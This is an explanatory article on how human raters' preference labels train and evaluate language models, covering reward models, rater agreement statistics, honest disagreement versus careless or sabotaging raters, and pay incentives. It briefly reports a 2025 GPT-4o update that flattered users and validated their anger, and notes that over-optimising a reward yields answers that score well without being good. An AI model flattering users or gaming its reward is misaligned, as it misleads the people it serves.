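# Human ratings of language-model answers: how raters are rewarded, whether they are sincere, and how bad ratings are found

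## How people's judgements of model answers are collected and used

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from the internet. A model that predicts text well may still ignore instructions or make up facts, so developers add a stage of training in which people judge its answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. Anyone who does this is a rater, whether they are a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary chatbot user. The prompt with its two answers is called a comparison, and the rater's recorded choice is called a preference label.

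Developers use preference labels to train models and to decide which of several models is best. Either way, they rely on the rater to have read both answers, understood them and given an honest opinion, but they mostly cannot observe whether the rater did so.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because nobody can write a formula for a good story or a kind tone. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on this kind of training, adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

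### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form of the process. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and used their judgements to turn GPT-3, an early large language model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions much better. One sample prompt asks for a story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal. If a rater reads two such stories and picks one, the prompt, the chosen story and the rejected story become one row in a dataset.

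The developers then fit a reward model to these rows. A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score instead of text. Training adjusts the model until its scores predict which answers people prefer.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. If story A has score a and story B has score b, the probability that a rater chooses A is

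P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters choose A is 50%. If A's score is 1.39 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)), or about 80%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, and 1.39 is the logarithm of four to one. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* points out that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so only the difference between scores matters and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

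For each label, training lowers −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. At a gap of 1.39, the model gives A a probability of 80%, so another label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.2 (one minus 0.8), while a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.8. Four labels for A therefore balance one for B, and the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the raters' split. This also means that, at that gap, one careless click for the weaker story offsets four considered choices of the better one.

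The next stage does not involve raters. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, because training too hard for a high score produces answers that score well without being good. The reward model thus extends the raters' choices, including their mistakes, to prompts they never saw. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

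Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons to update the language model without training a separate reward model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*). It still depends on the labels, so bad labels remain a problem.

### Who supplies the labels

Lambert says professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Most of these workers are contractors whom a data company recruits and manages. OpenAI found its 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Later projects are much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia to which over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions contributed. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Some OpenAI-related projects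 can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document mentioned in IBTimes' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays September 2026 reporting by the outlet 404 Media. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who take this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

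Crowd workers take on small tasks through an online platform, often with less training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used them for HH-RLHF, a dataset it released in 2022. It kept the instructions loose on purpose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it chose to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful and harmful. Volunteers built another early dataset, Open Assistant, in 2023. Wang and colleagues rate the quality of both as poor, partly because of limited quality controls and partly because the answers came from weak models. So the comparison with later datasets doesn't show how much the raters contributed to the poor quality.

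Ordinary users supply labels too, often without thinking of it as rating. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, pick one of two answers shown side by side, or vote on public sites such as Arena, which ranks models by visitors' choices.

Any of these sources can serve for training or for ranking. Ouyang and colleagues ranked their models by how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the instructions correctly could therefore give the same comparison opposite labels in the two tasks.

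In April 2025, OpenAI used user feedback both to train and to test an update of GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's reward signals. It then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures that included thumbs and side-by-side preferences. The update also flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI blames a combination of changes, so the thumbs data was at most part of the cause. Still, measuring users' approval was a poor way to detect excessive flattery.

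### What the rater fills in

In the simplest kind of comparison, a rater chooses between two answers. A thumbs-up is simpler still, since the rater judges only one answer.

In many projects, raters record how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters had to favour one answer unless they declared that neither was valid. Other scales allow a tie. In the parts of the dataset that Scale AI managed, ratings clustered near −2 and 2. In the multilingual part, which a company called Translated managed, they clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer ratings, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers, and the data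 don't show which explanation is right.

Ranking several answers at once saves time. OpenAI's raters ordered four to nine answers to each prompt, giving six to 36 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, however. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases. They had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together.

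In some projects, raters also give reasons for their choices. Wang and colleagues required a justification of 10 to 50 words with every choice, which gives a reviewer a written explanation to read as well as a number.

The remaining format scores each answer against a list of criteria. InstructGPT's raters gave an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made something up or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but replaced that question with narrower ones because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. More recent lists, known as rubrics, can be specific to a single prompt. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric's hard rules include naming exactly five artefacts,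 and its softer principles cover qualities such as clear organisation. AI systems now write and apply many such rubrics for training.

Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture based on the textbook, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the labels to chosen and rejected before training. The Nvidia team kept somewhat more. For each comparison, it averaged the three labels that agreed most closely and rounded the result, then excluded comparisons that came to zero from reward-model training.

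### What people still do now that AI systems rate too

Developers still collect human ratings, even though cheaper labels are available. According to the 2026 figures in Lambert's chapter, a human label costs a dollar or more, while a label from an AI system costs less than a cent. Some labels need neither a human nor an AI judge. In mathematics, for example, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

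AI labels haven't replaced human ones, although the work people do has changed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. That kind of noise shrinks as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias passes into the model. The rule understates human bias. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made GPT-4o more flattering, and Lambert himself lists a taste for flattery among the biases that human raters pass on. His more specific claim is easier to accept, that people are still needed at the edge of what models can do and to establish the correct answers that everyone else measures against.

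*HelpSteer3-Preference* argues that human specialists' labels must be worth something, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. The hiring suggests that the labels are useful, but it doesn't show how useful or for which tasks.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models, found that people working without AI help produced worse data than people and language models working together, particularly on objective tasks. Language models with tools checked mathematics and code more quickly and reliably than people did. However, different language models showed strong biases of their own when rating answers, which is a reason to keep people involved.

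Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. The French technology site Clubic gave details the same year in *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*. About a hundred contractors work on the project. For each task, they summarise in a sentence what the user wanted, compare four answers, and note at least three points on which the answers match or miss the intended behaviour. They then score each answer from 1 to 7 and justify their choice in writing, which is much more work than choosing between two answers. According to an extract from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by the website ConductAtlas, workers from data platforms not only give preferences but also do safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

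### Why the work is hard to check

An employer who pays people to label photographs of cats can check a sample of the labels against the photographs. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this kind of check fails for preference labels.

There is usually no correct answer on file to check a rating against. Two careful people may legitimately prefer different stories written for the same prompt. Even where the facts are clear, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The rater also has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A label that differs from a colleague's could therefore reflect carelessness or just a reasonable difference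 in judgement.

The other reason is that nobody can tell from the finished model how much effort one rater made. Training mixes everyone's labels, and developers then test the result on dozens of measures. The Nvidia dataset holds 40,476 comparisons, each labelled by three to five of the 6,400 raters, or roughly 20 to 30 labels per rater. If one rater had flipped a coin for every label, nobody could tell from the model's benchmark scores.

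Developers get evidence from the model late and in bulk. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the data company delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then the raters have moved on to other comparisons, and a disappointing result could equally come from the prompts, the instructions or the training code.

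## Honest disagreement, carelessness, strategy and sabotage told apart

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a comparison on which raters split. A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose the developer asked raters which answer they would rather receive, and most chose the short one. A rater who chose the long one could have done so for at least six reasons.

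The rater may like detail. This is honest disagreement, because the raters were all careful and sincere but chose differently. Or the rater may have made an honest mistake, perhaps by taking a link in the long answer as a sign of research when the page doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead links. The rater may also have clicked without reading, which is carelessness, or taken the choice from a colleague or a chatbot, which makes it a copied answer.

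The rater may also have read both answers, preferred the short one and lied by voting for the long one. This is a strategic misreport if they want future models to write longer answers, and sabotage if they picked the answer they think is worse to damage the model.

All six cases produce the same label in the dataset, but they call for different responses from the developer. A rater who likes detail has done nothing wrong. The developer can teach a rater who makes honest mistakes to check links, and can stop paying one who never reads the answers.

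### Sincerity, care and compliance

A rater is sincere if they report their own view, careful if they have read and thought enough to form one, and compliant if they follow the guidelines. A rater can have some of these qualities and lack others, as the table shows for a task whose guidelines ask for the rater's own preference.

| | Sincere? | Careful? | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
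| Honest mistake | Yes | Yes, but the view rests on an error | Tries to be |
| Carelessness | Has no view to report | No | No |
| Copied answer | No, reports someone else's view | No | No |
| Strategic misreport | No | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | No | Usually | No |

Some guidelines require raters to judge by something other than their own preference. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which surveys people's own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, in which people apply one belief set out in the guidelines. They complain that most dataset creators aim for neither, so the resulting labels don't record people's differing beliefs in a usable way or follow any one belief consistently.

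Whether a contractor is sincere when applying a rule they reject depends on the question they were asked. Suppose the guidelines favour answers that refuse to recommend physical punishment for pets. The contractor would rather see a list of acceptable methods, but chooses the refusal. The label is insincere if the question was "Which answer do you prefer?", but sincere, careful and compliant if it was "Which answer better follows the guidelines?", because the contractor has honestly reported what the guidelines require. In the second case, the developer would go wrong only by later citing the label as evidence of what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases.

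A rater who guesses what the majority will say is harder to judge. They may read both answers more closely than anyone else, but if the developer wanted people's own views, their label is insincere and distorts the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. Sincere raters would split 70 to 30, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers would settle at the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If every rater instead guesses the majority correctly, A gets all the labels, so the raters agree perfectly but the data no longer show the minority's preference.

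Some tasks do require raters to guess about other people, though. An InstructGPT rater who set aside their own taste to work out what the prompt's writer wanted was following instructions.

A careful rater with rare tastes has all three properties when the task asks for personal preference, yet can look worse than someone who doesn't read the answers at all. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A in every comparison, and this rater always sides with the other 20%. They will agree with a randomly chosen careful colleague 20% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. But when guidelines prescribe how to judge the answers, a rater who keeps following their own tastes instead is no longer doing the task.

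### A simple model of care

Liu and colleagues describe care with a single number, the careful share η (the Greek letter eta). This is the fraction of comparisons that a rater actually considers. In the rest, the rater flips a coin. If p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, the probability that this rater chooses A is

P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If four in five careful people prefer A in a comparison (p = 0.8), a rater who considers every comparison (η = 1) has an 80% chance of choosing A. The chance is 65% for a rater who considers half of the comparisons and 50% for one who considers none. Over enough comparisons like this, these differences will distinguish careful raters from careless ones.

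When p is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever η is. Careful raters read both answers and form a view, but they split evenly between the two, so counting how often each rater chooses A cannot show who read the answers. A later section describes other ways developers can estimate η, such as showing a rater the same comparison twice.

Close comparisons seem to be common. Liu and colleagues looked at four public preference datasets and found that people's preferences were unclear on most comparisons in three of them. They estimated p partly with reward models rather than by asking many people about each comparison.

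Even when p isn't 0.5, the labels alone can't distinguish honest disagreement from carelessness. If 65% of labels favour A, the raters may all be careful and divided 65 to 35, or half may be choosing at random while the careful half are divided 80 to 20.

The model is deliberately crude. It uses the same η for all of a rater's comparisons, although people presumably skim more when the answers are long. It also treats a careless choice as a coin flip, which doesn't describe a rater who always clicks the longer answer without reading.

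A model in which raters err only by answering at random leaves out dishonesty. Liu and colleagues contrast their raters, who misreport at random to save effort, with those in a model by Hao and Duan, who misreport on purpose to sway the result. If a careful, sincere rater would pick A 80% of the time, a saboteur who reads carefully and then reverses every choice would pick it only 20% of the time. Carelessness can't explain that rate, because flipping a coin on some or all of the answers can't bring it below 50%. However, a sincere rater with rare tastes could produce exactly the same labels as the saboteur.

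### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same comparison that match. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. Careful raters would agree that often if every comparison split them 84% to 16%, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Raters who would all choose the same answer after reading would also agree that often if each read only 68% of the comparisons and flipped a coin for the rest. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the agreement rate alone.

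Percentage agreement also counts matches that would occur by chance. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 73.9% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters. But the published figures imply that one of the two labels made up about 79.5% of all labels. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 67.4% of the time (0.795² + 0.205²).

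Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In a comparison of two answers, if each position on the screen wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%. OpenAI's 73% would then give a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.46. So nearly equal agreement rates can correspond to very different kappas.

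Several statistics measure how far raters agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa compares only two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, handles more raters by pooling everyone's labels, but researchers don't usually apply it to ordered scales. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It copes with missing labels and can count a reversal from "much better" to "much worse" as more serious than a small difference on the scale. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used it when they had four labels on an ordered scale for each comparison.

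None of these measures separates honest disagreement from carelessness. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a task asks for personal views, a low kappa can at best show that the task is subjective, and can't be used to measure the quality of the raters or the dataset.

### How much raters disagree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises OpenAI's early experiments, in which researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. For a 2020 project on summaries, OpenAI gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and agreement between researchers and raters reached 77%. Researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the same kind of work, so more training for the raters could hardly have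 removed the remaining disagreement.

The InstructGPT raters who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 73% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two sets of raters may have judged comparisons of different difficulty, but these figures are not evidence that screening raised agreement. Screening was meant partly to find people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, which is a different skill from agreeing with other raters.

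Anthropic's 2022 figure was lower, with its researchers agreeing with crowdworkers about 63% of the time on some 320 comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this poor, but suggests that the sample was unusually hard. Anthropic had selected crowdworkers by spot-checking the quality of their writing rather than by measuring agreement, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Good credentials don't guarantee agreement either. *HREF* (2024) recruited native English speakers with degrees and approval ratings above 99% on the platform Prolific, and their average agreement was 67.0%.

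Raters agree more often when they are given clearer questions and criteria. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on which answer was better overall. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, reports a larger rise in its quality checks, from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months of revised criteria and almost daily discussion.

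The Twitter experiment suggests why. A second group received detailed guidelines on hate speech and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A third group got the same question, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", but only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, even lower than for the people who gave their personal opinions. Without detailed rules, people seem to fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds official. The second group's high agreement shows that its members followed the guidelines, but they could still have disagreed with the guidelines, or with one another, about what is really hateful.

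Comparing answers was hardly more reliable than scoring them separately in a study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, although many developers prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable. The study used 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. Each student scored answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs. Two students judging the same pair made the same choice in 59% of direct comparisons, and in 54% when the researchers worked out the choice from their scores. The kappas were 0.40 and 0.38.

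The students weren't very consistent across the formats. The preference a student stated directly matched the one implied by that student's scores only 60% of the time. Only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual answers. That may go too far, because each pair had only two labels. Two people can agree by chance on a pair that would divide a larger group, and some of the low overlap must come from this.

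*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers contrary evidence from 14 studies, comparing the labels that people and 13 language models gave to texts. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time on clear texts, but only 66% on texts where the other people disagreed. This suggests that some texts are ambiguous for everyone. However, the people in these studies applied a codebook, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the format could influence raters' choices more.

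People don't always agree with themselves when they answer the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The study is small, but it suggests that not every difference between raters is a difference in taste. Changed choices don't prove carelessness either, since someone with an 80% chance of choosing A each time would repeat their choice in 68% of cases.

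*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to tell these explanations apart by modeling each label as a combination of what people in general believe, how the rater's interpretation differs, and error from the rater expressing that interpretation inconsistently. The last two are hard to separate if each rater sees each comparison only once.

### Evidence that the disagreement is honest

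Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree, using two datasets that kept every rater's label. They set aside cases in which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, where four raters judged each comparison, raters still favoured opposite answers in 39% of comparisons. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from Nvidia, the figure was 24%. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least one rater on each side thought their preferred answer was significantly better, so these weren't just close calls.

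The researchers then read samples of the disputed comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, since one rater may notice an error that another misses.

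Zhang and colleagues show that nearly all the disputed comparisons contain something over which careful people could differ. Their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). None of their ten categories is carelessness, so if a rater had flipped a coin on the necklace question, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

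For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers on eight factors, using shared instructions, and also interviewed them. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

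Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, whereas carelessness would scatter the scores at random. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might expect them to be especially careful. In the interviews, one put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. They may have come up with these reasons afterwards, and a sample of three is too small to show how common such divisions are. Still, the consistent differences and coherent explanations make this the clearest case here of honest disagreement.

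Raters who pass attention checks can still disagree often. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters who had passed both attention checks chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of raters agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. They may have paid attention throughout and found different arguments persuasive, or they may have paid attention only to the checks and guessed on the rest.

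### Whether to keep the disagreement or settle it

One objection to averaging careful raters' labels into a single correct answer is that their disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material, and averaging loses this information. Jafari and colleagues trace this objection to Aroyo and Welty's work on CrowdTruth. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, extends the criticism to every stage of machine learning. She argues that developers try to minimise variation because they assume that a correct answer exists, and so they overlook questions that have several plausible answers.

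The objection is partly valid for reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other nearly as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained the models on every label instead of the majority's choice. A language model trained on such scores can learn to write for one side of a real disagreement as if the other side didn't exist. Reward models that predicted a range of scores, rather than a single number, were better at identifying the comparisons that divided raters.

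But a chatbot has to give some answer to the necklace question, and it can't be both long and short. Ouyang and colleagues accept that nobody can train one system to suit everyone's preferences at once. Röttger and colleagues make a stronger case for choosing a single standard. A social media company needs a model that applies its content policy, whatever its moderators think of the policy. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the standard. Once there is a standard, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either problem.

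These positions conflict less than they seem to. A developer who needs one target has to make a choice, but not necessarily by majority vote. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group. A developer can do this only by keeping the individual labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset of varied preferences, similarly treats the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and doesn't recommend that models follow all of them.

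Some of the variation in labels is noise, so keeping every label isn't enough. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. A developer can learn from a rater who always prefers short answers, but not from one who flips a coin. The developer needs many labels from each rater to tell the two apart, and many raters per comparison to find out how opinion divides. Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture requires dozens, if not hundreds, of people per item. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one label on most comparisons. With a single label, a developer can't see whether people disagree, and if they do, the model learns only one person's side.

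## How paid and volunteer raters are rewarded

A rater needs several minutes to read two long answers properly but only seconds to pick one at random. Developers usually can't tell which the rater did, so the quality of the ratings depends a lot on whether the reward makes careful reading worth the extra time.

### What each form of reward encourages

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three ways of paying people for the same task. In the task, taken from the volunteer project Planet Hunters, people search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips caused by a planet passing in front. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them per graph, per unit of time or per dip marked, regardless of accuracy.

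The researchers had to block an obvious abuse of each pay scheme. Workers paid per graph could click through without looking, so everyone had to spend at least five seconds on each graph. Workers paid by the minute could sit idle, so the task ended after three minutes of inactivity. Workers paid per dip could mark dips everywhere, so the researchers allowed at most eight per graph. These limits stopped only the crudest abuses. The three schemes cost about the same, but the quality of the work and the time people spent on it differed significantly between them.

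Raters paid by the hour have no reason to rush a comparison, but no reason to concentrate on it either. Raters paid per task earn more by working faster. A bonus for good work encourages care as long as the developer can recognise good work, which is difficult, as the next section discusses.

On Mechanical Turk, employers can also reject finished work without paying for it. A rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of their past work that employers have accepted. Employers can use this rating to decide who sees a task, so a worker can lose future jobs because of one rejection. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers an IQ questionnaire and found that groups with high reputations did better than groups with low ones. This is a reason to select workers by reputation, but it doesn't show that fear of a bad reputation made anyone try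 harder.

Time limits discourage raters on hourly pay from working slowly, but a limit can be too short for an unusually hard comparison. Suppose a platform pays for at most ten minutes and a comparison needs fifteen. The rater can work five minutes for free, skip the last checks or guess. If the platform pays nothing for late work, guessing becomes more attractive, because a rater who takes fifteen minutes also loses the pay for the first ten.

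The largest reward a platform controls is usually access to more work. The platform can give trusted raters more tasks or close a rater's account, which matters most to raters who depend on the income.

### How a check changes the sum

When raters are paid per comparison, a higher fee makes hurrying more profitable. Suppose the fee is $1. A rater who reads both answers carefully takes six minutes per comparison, so they complete ten an hour and earn $10. A rater who skims and then guesses takes two minutes, so they complete 30 an hour and earn $30. Doubling the fee doubles both incomes, which widens the gap between them from $20 to $40 an hour.

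Now suppose the developer secretly checks one comparison in ten against a known correct answer. The careful rater gets 5% of these wrong and the guesser 50%. On average, the careful rater fails 0.05 checks an hour (10 × 0.1 × 0.05) and the guesser fails 1.5 (30 × 0.1 × 0.5). The effect on their pay depends on the penalty.

| Rule | Careful rater, per hour | Guesser, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $10.00 | $30.00 |
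| Lose the $1 fee for a failed check | $9.95 | $28.50 |
| Lose $15 for a failed check | $9.25 | $7.50 |
| Lose $15 if a checked label differs from a colleague's | $5.95 | $7.50 |

Refusing to pay for a failed comparison does almost nothing to discourage guessing. Careful rating pays better than guessing only when the penalty exceeds about $13.80. Few platforms could fine someone $15 over a $1 task, but closing an account can cost a rater much more. If a single failure closed the account, a guesser would last 40 minutes on average and a careful rater 20 hours, so the rule would eventually remove careful raters too.

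The last row covers the case where the developer has no known answers and checks each label against another rater's. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If careful raters failed checks that often, they would lose $4.05 an hour to penalties, and guessing would again pay better than careful rating. A penalty that works well on clear questions can therefore reward carelessness on questions where honest people disagree.

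### Experiments on pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. According to a Pennsylvania Gazette report on a talk by Watts, the researchers secretly put each person on one of three pay grades. People on higher pay did more work, but it was no more accurate.

The Gazette mentions a bonus for accuracy, but two later papers, including *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), describe a fixed fee per task. That paper notes that a worker on a fixed fee does better by finishing a task to the minimum standard and starting another. It also reports that better-paid workers gave a higher figure when asked what the task was worth. Workers seem to have used their own pay as the starting point for judging fair pay, so the better-paid ones may not have felt generously treated.

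Mason and Watts also compared paying workers for each task with paying them only after they finished a whole bundle of tasks. According to Mao and colleagues, workers put in more effort when they had to finish the bundle.

Yin and colleagues tested bonuses that depended on performance. Workers looked for five differences between two pictures, then did the same with a second pair. They earned one cent per task, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for finding all five differences. The size of the bonus had no significant effect on performance when it stayed the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found fewer differences in the second task than in the first, and the change in their score was 0.62 differences worse than for workers offered 4 cents both times. If raters react in the same way, cutting their pay during a project could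 do more harm than paying the lower rate from the start.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentives. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers to the same questions. Predicting what others will say may make people think harder about a question that has a correct answer. But when raters are asked which story they prefer, the same incentive gives them a reason to report the majority's taste instead of their own. The later section on paying raters by comparison with other raters covers schemes designed to avoid this.

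Most of the other incentives made little difference. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues suggest that the performance bonuses were too small to matter, at only three cents on top of a 30-cent fee. They ran experiments to find out why performance pay had improved work in some studies and not in others.

In the first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, while others got the extra $1 regardless. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The performance bonus was cheaper, at 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50, because about half of the workers offered it earned it.

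An unconditional dollar did buy better work here, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues think the reason is that workers fear rejection. Among workers without a bonus, those promised payment for finding just one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without that promise. Workers apparently assume that an employer may reject poor work, so a higher fee gives them more to lose. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* also notes that several studies have found benefits from higher pay where employers can verify accuracy. When there's no correct answer, a rater who fears rejection may try to guess what the employer wants.

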